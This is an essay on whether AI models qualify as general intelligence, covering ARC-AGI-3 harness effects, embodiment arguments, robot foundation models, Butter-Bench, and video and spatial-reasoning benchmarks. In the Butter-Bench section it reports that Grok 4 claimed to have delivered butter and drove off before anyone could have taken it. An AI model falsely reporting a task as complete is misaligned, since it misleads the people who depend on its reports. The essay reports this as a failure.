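In March 2026, no leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, OpenAI found part of the reason for the low scores. The harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had a record of its moves but not of the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

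OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the fix. OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, which replaces old messages with a summary when the context window fills up, instead of dropping them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

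GPT-6 Astra did much better in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
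| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More thinking mostly helped with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the other. The score in the top row nearly tripled, which is odd because a model set to do no extra reasoning presumably has little hidden reasoning to preserve. Some of the improvement attributed to "kept reasoning" may therefore come from compaction, or simply from a fuller record of the game.

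A high score on this test can come from the harness rather than the model. One harness that researchers wrote with a few of the public games in mind raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97% on one game but left it at zero on another. But Astra's 99.9% came with its better harness, which contains nothing about the games and only lets the model keep its train of thought, as human players do without trying.

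Astra outperformed the median person on 96% of levels when run at maximum effort in that harness, but the median covers only people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. Astra's notes help explain why they didn't. It wrote down each game's rules in its own compact shorthand and used it to plan several moves ahead. The best run cost about $340 a game, while the human testers received roughly $13. But Astra learned new games in fewer moves than the testers, without any change to its weights, which is strong evidence against the claim that a model with fixed weights can't learn anything new.

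After Astra's result, ARC Prize stood by its warning about perfect scores and did not claim that the model was AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of what people deal with. This is consistent with Chollet's definition, which requires a system to learn efficiently across a whole range of tasks. The games cover only a narrow part of any such range.

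The result also doesn't show whether Astra can gain lasting skill. The designers made the games as different as they could, and rejected a pair if one short program could play both. Experience with one game therefore helps little in the next, so a model can't raise its score by accumulating it. To test for lasting skill, an experiment could give Astra a long series of related games, compare it with a copy that keeps nothing from earlier games, and retest Astra on the first game a month later.

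## Whether general intelligence needs a body

GPT-6 Astra beat most people at the games of ARC-AGI-3 by choosing keys to press and squares to click. Like the 2024 models, it had no body. People who think lacking a body rules a model out of AGI may mean that a body is part of intelligence, that words get their meaning only through contact with the world, or that a general system must be able to do physical work. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. For example, they might think that a model understands every word it uses but isn't general because it can't mop a floor.

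### A body as part of intelligence

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) against the AI of the time, which applied explicit rules to explicit facts. If a second rule determines when the first applies, a third is needed to determine when the second does, so at some point something other than a rule has to pick out what matters. Dreyfus thought that in people, a body with needs and practised skills does this. A hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the bread without first considering everything else in the room.

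Neural networks seem to be an exception to the argument, since they learn what is relevant from examples. Dreyfus answered in a 1992 edition that any set of examples fits countless generalisations, and that a network would learn the human ones only if it shared our needs and had a body like ours. The kiwi problem from 2024 seems to support him, because o1-mini subtracted five kiwis just because they were small. But the preview version of o1 lost much less accuracy on such problems than GPT-4o did, and OpenAI had added training in reasoning, not a body. A model can also learn what people find relevant from the enormous amount they have written.

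In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that perceiving and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can do both. He inferred this from evolution, which took billions of years to get from single cells to animals that move and sense their surroundings well, whereas people invented writing only about 5,000 years ago.

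AI has developed in nearly the opposite order. GPT-4o could explain tax law when no robot could reliably tidy a stranger's bedroom. Brooks's defenders can reply that language models took a shortcut by training on text written by people with bodies. That is probably right, but it concedes the main point, because a system doesn't need its own body if it can get the benefits of one from people's writing.

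*The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, gives the most thorough version of the claim that intelligence needs a body. They argue that a creature and the world it experiences take shape together through what the creature does, rather than the mind forming an inner picture of a world that is already there. Their evidence includes a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day. During those hours, one kitten in each pair walked around and pulled the other in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things. The walkers later behaved normally, while the passengers bumped into objects and fell off edges.

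The experiment shows that kittens have to move to learn to guide their movements by sight, but it didn't test whether abstract skills such as algebra also depend on movement. Even the kittens that had been carried caught up after two days of moving freely. Varela, Thompson and Rosch would answer that abstract thought grows out of bodily experience, as when people say that prices go up. Children may well learn to think that way, but that doesn't settle whether abstract thought can develop without a body.

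People with near-total paralysis provide one test of whether intelligence needs a body. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, could move little except his left eyelid after a stroke in 1995, but he dictated a memoir by blinking while an assistant recited the alphabet. Like Stephen Hawking, Bauby had moved normally for decades, so his case refutes only the view that a mind needs a working body at every moment. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, are a harder case for Varela and colleagues because those with the more severe forms never walk. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and teenagers with various forms of the disease and found that their average intelligence was normal. However, even the most severely affected could see, hear and feel. Intelligence can develop with very little movement, but no human case can show whether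 it could develop without a body.

### Whether words need contact with the world

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad thought that a computer that manipulates symbols by their shape is in the same position, and that its output means something only to the people who read it. For the symbols to have meaning for the computer itself, he thought, some of them must be linked directly to things through senses that can, for example, recognize a horse.

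Some symbols can get their meaning from other symbols. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise one at first sight. Harnad, Philippe Vincent-Lamarre and others later treated dictionaries as networks of definitions, and reported in 2016 that about 1% of the words were enough to define all the rest. On Harnad's account, then, a system might need contact with the world for only a small share of its words.

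Emily M. Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to convey, which is usually about something outside language, and argue that a system trained only on words can't learn that link. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, and a clever octopus taps it. The octopus has never encountered anything on land, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and pass for one of the islanders. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks for help making a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus doesn't know what to suggest.

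Language models can now give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could reply that the web is full of such advice, while the octopus had overheard only two islanders. But if enough text lets a system pass any test in words, the argument shifts from what the system can do to whether its good answers amount to understanding. That question doesn't matter under a definition of AGI based on performance.

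Bender and Koller also limit their argument to systems trained only on words, and they accept that a system might learn some meaning if its training includes something the words are about. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on images and sound as well as text, so the octopus argument, read strictly, doesn't cover it. Training that runs a model's code against tests also connects symbols with their effects. Harnad's requirement is stricter, since he thinks a system must be able to act on things as well as perceive them. But a model doesn't need a body to use a camera or run tests, so words could need grounding without the model needing a body.

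### Coffee and paid jobs

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that a machine would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, work out how to use the coffee machine, and locate the coffee, water and a mug. Nils Nilsson, who helped build the early mobile robot Shakey, proposed a broader test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). He argued that machines with human-level AI should be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay, and proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs machines can do. The AGI Society lists both among the proposed tests of general intelligence.

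Both tests require a general system to do what ordinary people do, and much of that is physical. One objection is that they measure a system's equipment as well as its intelligence. In 2012 Leigh Hochberg and colleagues described a woman who had been unable to speak or use her limbs since a stroke almost 15 years earlier. Using a brain implant, she steered a robot arm to lift a bottle of coffee to her mouth and drank from it in four of six attempts. The arm gave her a new ability, but nobody would say it made her intelligent.

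A supporter of the coffee test can accept this and let the model use a robot too. The woman used the arm successfully because she already knew what she wanted and could judge what the arm was doing. If a model still can't make coffee with a good robot, it lacks some ability that the robot doesn't supply.

If a translator works only through a computer, a model might do her job equally well without her clients noticing. But she can also do physical tasks, and Nilsson's test covers all jobs. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. Working from home isn't quite the same as working on a computer, since some people do physical work at home and many who have to be on site spend most of the day at a desk. As a rough guide, though, a system confined to a computer could do fewer than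 half of all jobs, however intelligent it was.

### Moravec's paradox and the first robot models

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests but not a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued, much as Brooks had, that evolution has refined sight and movement for so long that people see and move effortlessly and underestimate how hard it is, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it.

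A shortage of data on physical movement is another part of the explanation. People have put trillions of words online, but hardly anybody records their joint angles and grip forces during everyday tasks such as making a sandwich.

In July 2023 Google DeepMind tried to make up for the shortage of robot data with knowledge from the web. It built RT-2 by taking a model trained on online images and text and training it further on recordings that 13 robots had collected over 17 months in office kitchens. The recordings represented each action as eight whole numbers: one for whether the task was finished, six for the movement and rotation of the robot's hand, and one for the gripper. Each movement number had 256 possible values, so if the hand could travel up to 10 centimetres either way in one step, neighbouring values would be about 0.8 millimetres apart. RT-2 could then output movements in the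 same way as sentences. Google called it a vision-language-action model, meaning one that takes in images and instructions and outputs robot movements.

RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in situations that its robot data did not cover, compared with 32% for its predecessor. When asked for an object that could serve as a hammer, it picked a rock. It had evidently learned something about rocks from the web, but it could make only the kinds of movement in its robot data. The largest version was also slow, choosing a new movement one to three times a second.

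### From images and words to movement

Newer models move robots more smoothly. The company Physical Intelligence introduced its first general model, π0, in October 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). Someone might ask a robot running π0 to put a mug in the sink, for example.

The software cuts each camera image into small squares, then turns each square and each token of the instruction into a list of numbers. It also takes in the current positions of the robot's joints. A transformer combines all of these inputs, so the word "mug" affects how much weight the network gives to the part of the image showing the mug.

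Another part of the network produces the movement, up to a second of it at once, as 50 successive settings for all the joints. It starts with random settings $A_0$ and corrects them in ten steps:

$$A_{k+1} = A_k + \tfrac{1}{10}\, v_\theta\!\left(A_k, \tfrac{k}{10}, o\right)$$

Here $o$ stands for the images, the instruction and the joint positions, and $v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of which way to change the settings to make them more like a human demonstrator's. Developers train the network by blending recorded movements with random noise and having it predict the difference between the two.

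The random start keeps the network from averaging different demonstrations. If half the demonstrators reached around a glass to the left and half to the right, a model that predicted the average would drive the hand into the glass. From a random start, the corrections lead to one side or the other. The robot then carries out about half a second of the movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the network runs again.

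Longer jobs need a plan. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google's July 2026 system, in which a reasoning model observes the room, breaks the request into steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model moves the robot. If a step fails, the system can try to correct it. Google says this works for tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

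### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published a test on 17 September 2026 that comes fairly close to Wozniak's. It rented 30 homes around San Francisco, where robots running its Helix 2.5 model had to tidy the living room, make the bed and fold towels. Figure collected no data in those homes beforehand. According to the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, to pass the tidying task a robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure.

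The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A version without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9%. Both versions had practised the three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. If each chore independently had a 56% chance of success, a robot would complete all three in about 18% of homes. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, sees a substantial gap between this and dependable housework. Some of Figure's peers say the model does not generalise at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

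Helix 2.5's predecessor started from a ready-made vision-language model, but Figure started Helix 2.5 from random weights and pretrained it entirely on human behaviour. Its skill at making beds therefore didn't come from a chatbot's knowledge. GPT-4o likewise learned tax law without practising any physical task, which is a problem for Brooks, who expected physical skill to be the foundation of abstract knowledge.

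Google's results vary a lot with the robot's hand. DeepMind's own figures, reported in eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, show 89.6% success at precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper but only 40% at a ziplock-bag task with a five-fingered hand. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to become faster and more precise. Google announced a successor on 10 November, which Parada (2026) presents in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as more dexterous, more reliable and safer.

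Physical Intelligence has evidence that skills can transfer between bodies. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, its π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms after practicing folding only on much smaller, hobby-grade ones. Customers still have to adapt the company's models to their own work, which takes much more preparation than an experienced cleaner needs for a new building. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which customers upload data from their robots and tune a model on it before use.

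### A language model in charge of a robot

A robot may drop a towel because it has poor judgement or because its hands are clumsy. Andon Labs, the company behind the vending-machine simulation, designed *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) to depend almost entirely on judgement. The test put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and no arms. Other software handled mapping and obstacles. The model received photographs and a map, and chose commands such as driving forward, going to a point on the map or sending somebody a message.

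The robot had to deliver butter in a building. Sharrock and colleagues split this job into five smaller tasks and added a complete delivery with a 15-minute limit. Each model tried every task five times. Three people also operated the robot remotely with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

| | Find the packages | Identify the bag with butter | Notice that the user has moved | Wait for confirmed pick-up | Plan a long route | Complete delivery | Average |
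|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

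Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude by only one run out of 30, so the order at the top means little. The gap between models and people is much too large to dismiss, even though only three people took part. Digitimes quotes Petersson as concluding that "LLMs are not ready to be robots".

When Sharrock and colleagues tested language models controlling a robot, Grok 4 reported delivering the butter and drove off to its charger six seconds later, too soon for anybody to have taken it. Claude turned left and right to get a better view of a bag, turned too far, and gave up because it was lost. Sharrock and colleagues judged that Claude's 60% score on the long route was mostly luck, because repeated failed attempts happened to carry the robot around the right corner. In earlier trials, models drove towards stairs until somebody told them that the robot had wheels.

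The people had the same wheels, camera and map as the models, so a missing body can't explain the difference in results. Several of the failures are the kind Dreyfus predicted. Anyone who has handed something to a colleague knows, without needing a rule, that a delivery isn't over until the colleague has it. But one line of instructions might have fixed the waiting task, and the result doesn't show whether the models lacked a body or just practice at such jobs.

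Gemini ER 1.5, which Google tuned for reasoning about the physical world, did worse than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is only weak evidence that the tuning didn't help, because Gemini ER 1.5 may have started from a smaller model.

The scores are also old. The best models rose from below 1% to almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3 between March and September 2026, so the 40% score from October 2025 is a poor guide to how well Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do with the same robot.

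### LeCun's learner driver

In July 2026 Yann LeCun challenged people who believed that AI had reached human level to explain why there were no capable household robots, and why no car could learn to drive as quickly as a learner driver. He has long said that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. In November, after Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that there weren't even fully self-driving cars yet, as the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) reported. Waymo's taxis already carry passengers without a driver in several American cities, so his reply is right only if "fully" means anywhere and in any conditions.

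Defenders of language models reply that these examples concern robotics, not general intellect. A person who is too clumsy to drive can still be an excellent lawyer. This is a good reply for household robots, as long as it doesn't blame the hardware. People can steer these robots through chores, which is how developers collect much of their training data, so the motors and grippers are often good enough and the robots lack the software to control them. But software that controls a grip well may have little to do with what most people mean by intellect.

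The reply is weaker against the example of the learner driver, because that example is about how much practice a system needs, and Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn from little experience. But a 17-year-old learner has already been awake for about 100,000 hours, and has spent many of them watching things move and avoiding collisions with them. A fair comparison has to include that experience, and LeCun himself wants machines to acquire something like it by learning from video.

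Even with that experience included, robots seem to need far more. Figure says its collection of human behaviour grows by about 35 minutes every second, according to 腾讯科技. That is about 50,000 hours a day, or a teenager's whole waking life every two days. Robots trained on material from the collection still failed 44% of their chores. Recordings of other people are less useful than one's own experience, and Figure may have used only part of the collection, but LeCun appears to be right that robots learn much less from each hour than people do.

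### Which definitions require a body

A 2024 model does not meet Gubrud's definition or pass Wozniak's test, because both require a body, or at least machines it can control. The desk jobs it can do count toward human level on Nilsson's test, but they could never be enough on their own.

OpenAI's charter is harder to apply because it requires a system to outperform people at "most economically valuable work" without specifying whether that includes physical jobs. Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs people can do from home account for less than half of American jobs and less than half of wages, so if physical jobs count, a system confined to a computer probably can't qualify. If OpenAI meant only desk work, as Morris and colleagues suppose, the lack of a body doesn't matter.

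The definitions of Marcus, Morris and colleagues, Legg and Hutter, and Chollet don't make a body necessary.

Critics who rely on the coffee test have to show that GPT-4o would have failed it even with a robot arm. Its lack of hands isn't enough, because engineers could connect a 2024 model to a robot, and some did. GPT-4o very probably would have failed, since even the best models of 2025, using a robot that needed no hands, completed the butter delivery in only 40% of attempts.

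## Video and combined senses

In Butter-Bench, language models received single photographs from the robot, whereas people follow a moving scene, hear it, and act while it is still changing. One model from 2024 could already take in an hour of video, so critics were partly wrong to say that the models of that year could do little of this.

### What the 2024 models could watch

GPT-4o was natively multimodal, while ChatGPT's old voice mode was a chain of separate models and lost whatever the first one didn't transcribe. It also couldn't laugh or sing, OpenAI explained, because the model in the middle produced only text. A chain for video loses information in the same way. If one model captions a clip "a man puts a cup on the table" and another answers questions from the caption, the second model can't tell whether he slammed the cup down.

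A recording is easier for a model to follow than live video because the model has the whole clip before it answers, and nothing changes while it works. With live video, it may have to respond to the start of an event before the event is over.

Developers who wanted GPT-4o to analyse a video had to cut it into still images, at two to four a second, and leave out the sound, while Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted whole video files. Live video did not arrive until December 11th, when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash to developers with a service that streamed camera images and sound to the model, at first for about two minutes at a time. A day later, OpenAI began giving paying ChatGPT users live video in voice mode.

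At the end of 2024, Google's and OpenAI's main models could take in video, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 could not. There was also evidence that models understood long videos poorly. HourVideo, a benchmark that Stanford researchers published that year, has five-way multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of 20 minutes to two hours. People answered 85% correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro 37%. GPT-4, working from written captions of the videos, got about 26%, and guessing would get 20%. Gemini's lead over GPT-4 suggests that native video input helped, though the language models also differed.

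### How video becomes tokens

A video is a series of still pictures, or frames, usually 24 to 30 a second. Software keeps only some of the frames. As with the robot model π0, it cuts each one into small squares, called patches, which become tokens in the context window. Timestamps between the frames let the model work out when something happened.

Google's *Video understanding*, a page for developers, gives Gemini's standard rate as one frame a second and 258 tokens a frame, or 66 at low resolution. At the higher figure, one hour takes

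$$3{,}600 \text{ frames} \times 258 \text{ tokens} = 928{,}800 \text{ tokens}$$

The soundtrack adds 32 tokens a second, or 115,200 an hour. With timestamps, the total is about 300 tokens a second. Anand's *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes earlier Google documentation that gives the same rates and puts the capacity of a million-token window at slightly less than an hour of video.

Newer models use fewer tokens per frame by default. Google's *Media resolution* lists 70 for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, and 280 at a high setting meant for dense text and small details. At 70, the frames in an hour of video take 252,000 tokens, and a million-token window holds nearly three hours of video with sound.

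At one frame a second, the model gets about one thirtieth of the frames the camera recorded. A cup that falls off an 80-centimetre table hits the floor in 0.4 seconds, so there is a 60% chance that no sampled frame shows it in the air. The model then has to infer the fall from a frame of the cup on the table and a later one of pieces on the floor, which is easy. It is much harder to tell from such frames whether a tennis ball landed in or out, and somebody who claps exactly twice a second will be in the same position in every frame. Developers can raise the frame rate, but at 30 frames a second and 258 tokens per frame, a million tokens cover about two minutes of video.

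Google introduced a partial remedy on 1 September 2026, according to Agentpedia (2026). In "agentic" mode, the model reads a recording's transcript and then loads the stretches of video that seem relevant. It can also load a short stretch at a higher frame rate to find split-second events, as PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* describes. Google says this mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and gives results about 7% better. It should work well when something in the transcript or the coarse frames shows where to look, but it could still miss a brief, silent event that leaves no trace in either.

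### LeCun's comparison with a child

Yann LeCun argues that text alone contains too little data to produce human-level intelligence. In 2024 he put the training text of a large language model at $10^{13}$ tokens of two bytes each, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and he assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second:

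$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

The child has therefore received more than 50 times as much data through sight as the model's training text contains, though a person would need over 100,000 years to read that text.

The factor of 50 depends heavily on its assumptions. In later talks LeCun assumed one byte a second per fibre and a larger training set of $3 \times 10^{13}$ tokens at three bytes each. These assumptions give nearly equal totals, $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ bytes for the child and $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ for the model. The lower figure for the eye is probably more accurate. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, or a little over one byte a second per fibre.

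Much of this data is also redundant. A child who looks at a bedroom wall for a minute receives over 100 million bytes and learns almost nothing from most of them. Streaming services shrink high-definition films more than two-hundredfold with little visible loss, while ordinary compression shrinks text only a few times. LeCun replies that redundancy makes learning possible, because a system can learn to predict one part of a scene from another only if the parts are related. That is a fair reply, but it means byte counts are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, and even a short sentence such as "the stove is hot" passes on what somebody else learned by looking and touching.

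People who grow up blind are a more direct test of whether general intelligence requires four years of visual data. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one and became professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711, where he lectured on optics. His case shows that general intelligence can develop without most visual experience, but not that text is enough, because he could still hear, touch and move around, and blind people can perceive space through their other senses.

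LeCun's argument is more useful as a prediction about particular skills. It implies that a system trained mainly on text should be relatively bad at what small children learn by watching, such as where things are in a room and what happens when one object hits another. Tests of spatial reasoning and intuitive physics largely confirm this for the models of 2024.

### Two routes to a world model

LeCun wants machines to watch video and learn a world model, an internal model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Video is harder to predict than text. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but there are too many possible next frames to list. Even a 100-by-100 grid of black or white pixels has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible versions. A network that makes a single best guess for each pixel tends to average the possible futures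 and produce a blurry image.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, avoids the problem by not predicting pixels. JEPA stands for "joint-embedding predictive architecture", and an embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input. Developers hide large parts of a clip. An encoder $E$ turns the visible parts $x$ into embeddings, and a predictor $P$ uses these to guess the embeddings of the hidden parts $y$. Training lowers the difference:

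$$L = \left\| P\big(E_\theta(x)\big) - E_{\bar\theta}(y) \right\|_1$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights. The encoder could learn to give every clip the same embedding, which would make the prediction perfect but useless. To discourage this, the target comes from a second copy of the encoder. Its weights $\bar\theta$ are a slow-moving average of the first copy's weights, and the training step doesn't adjust them directly.

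If a clip shows a car passing a tree, an embedding can record where the car is heading and leave out how each leaf flutters. V-JEPA 2 learned to produce such embeddings from over a million hours of video. Meta then trained an added predictor on about 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the results of actions. A robot could then choose movements by comparing their predicted outcomes with a picture of the goal.

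Video generators do have to produce the leaves. Google's Veo 3, from May 2025, refines random noise step by step into a clip of about eight seconds with matching sound, as π0 does for movements. This avoids the blur, but the user can't intervene once the clip has begun. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced that August, generates 24 frames a second, each based on the earlier frames and the user's latest movement. If a user turns away from a painted wall and then turns back, the paint is usually still there. At launch, its worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes and its visual memory reached back about one minute. Of these systems, Genie 3 most obviously fits the definition of a world model, because it was built to respond to actions.

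A generator that produces convincing pictures may also have learned something about how the world works. In 2025 Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Veo 3 for videos of an object moving through a maze. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes in at least one of ten attempts, while Veo 2 solved 14%. But a generator can reach the right final picture by letting the object pass through a wall, so He, Wei and colleagues argue in *VGI-Bench* that tests should require a valid process as well as a plausible ending.

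### Questions about rooms and routes

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, introduced VSI-Bench, which has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces. The model watches somebody walk through an apartment, for example, and then has to say how many chairs it contains, how far the keyboard is from the television, or which way to turn on a route. For numerical answers, a guess $\hat{y}$ of a true value $y$ scores

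$$\text{MRA} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{1}\left( \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y} < 1 - \theta \right), \qquad \theta = 0.5,\ 0.55,\ \dots,\ 0.95$$

which means that it gets a tenth of a mark for each of ten increasingly strict error limits it meets. A guess of 3.2 metres for a distance of 2.5 is 28% too high. It meets the limits from 50% down to 30% and scores one half.

People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions. The best model of 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 33 points lower. People scored at least 94% on questions about layout and order, but their lead was much smaller on questions about measurements, which people also find hard.

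Yang and colleagues attributed about 71% of the errors they examined to faulty spatial reasoning, such as confusing the camera's left with the left of somebody standing elsewhere in the room. They also had Gemini place the objects it had seen on a 10 by 10 grid. It got the distance between neighbouring objects right to within one square 64% of the time, but did much worse for objects far apart. Drawing the grid before answering raised its score on one kind of distance question from 46% to 56%. Asking it to reason step by step in words lowered its average score on the whole benchmark, although it helped a little on general questions about video.

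Those scores are out of date, and some of the answers used to grade them were wrong. *ReVSI* (2026) reports that the 3D scans behind VSI-Bench missed objects plainly visible in the videos, and that always answering "2" scored 62% on the counting questions. Some questions also asked about objects that appeared in none of the frames a model received. With corrected questions, Gemini 3 Pro's counting score rose from 45% to 60%, while those of several open models fell sharply. Gemini's overall score hardly changed, at 61%.

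*ReVSI* also removed every video frame that showed a certain kind of object, then asked how many of that object there were. People always answered zero. GPT-5.2 did so 74% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 62%. Models that other teams had tuned specifically for spatial questions almost never did. They had evidently learned how many chairs, for example, a room usually has, and gave that number whether or not the video showed any.

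By November 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 53% on the original VSI-Bench by itself and 66% with *Space-X* (2026), a harness that selects the useful parts of a video and keeps a record of objects and events across frames. The harness raised the route planning score from 53% to 88%, but the counting score only from 46% to 50%. Much of the weakness in route planning therefore came from failing to keep track of objects and events across frames, as Gemini's grids had suggested two years earlier.

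Larger spaces are harder for models. On *GST-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a model can form an overall picture of a place from video, people scored 79% and the best of 22 models, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 43%. On *KilometerVision* (2026), which covers longer routes, GPT-5 rose from 45% to 57% when it received more than the standard 32 frames, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 38% even with 600. Both benchmarks appeared in late summer 2026, but these results are for models from 2025.

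Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested newer ones in September. On spatial questions about three-dimensional scenes and multiple views, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.6% and people 94.1%. On video understanding, which appears to combine VSI-Bench with expert-level questions about specialist videos, the scores were:

| | Video understanding |
|---|---|
| People | 82.6% |
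| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.3% |
| Qwen 3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 70.2% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 64.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.0% |

So the best models are within about seven points of people, at least on clips that mostly last minutes rather than hours. They are weaker at identifying exactly when something happened. In another of Rasheed and colleagues' tests, the model had to give an event's start and end. An answer counted only if its overlap with the true interval was at least 70% of the total time the two covered. Astra managed this for 38.6% of events, slightly more than a specialist model, but it was 6.5 points behind a specialist at tracing the outlines of moving objects from frame to frame.

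### Physically impossible events

Psychologists test what babies know about physics by showing them impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and measuring whether they look longer than they do at possible ones. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this test for AI with 1,416 computer-generated videos. The impossible ones break one of four rules: objects keep existing when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other.

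The videos come in sets of four. In one set, two videos show a ball rolling down a path towards a brick. In the first it bounces off, which is possible, and in the second it goes straight through, which is impossible. The other two videos have no brick, so rolling straight on is possible and suddenly changing direction is impossible. A model can't pass the test by learning that one kind of movement always looks wrong, because each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other.

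Bordes and colleagues tested whether models could tell possible events from impossible ones, a task on which guessing scores 50%. They asked language models whether each video was plausible. For models that predict video, they measured surprise, the gap between the prediction and what happened, which they expected to be larger for impossible events.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
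| People | – | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.8% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |

Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best run, so the results make the models look better than they typically are. V-JEPA was nearly perfect on the original test, with its simple scenes, but fell almost to chance on the realistic ones. Limited memory may be one reason. Objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2, and the predictive models typically process only 16 to 32 frames at a time, so the frames that showed an object may no longer be available to the model when the object should reappear.

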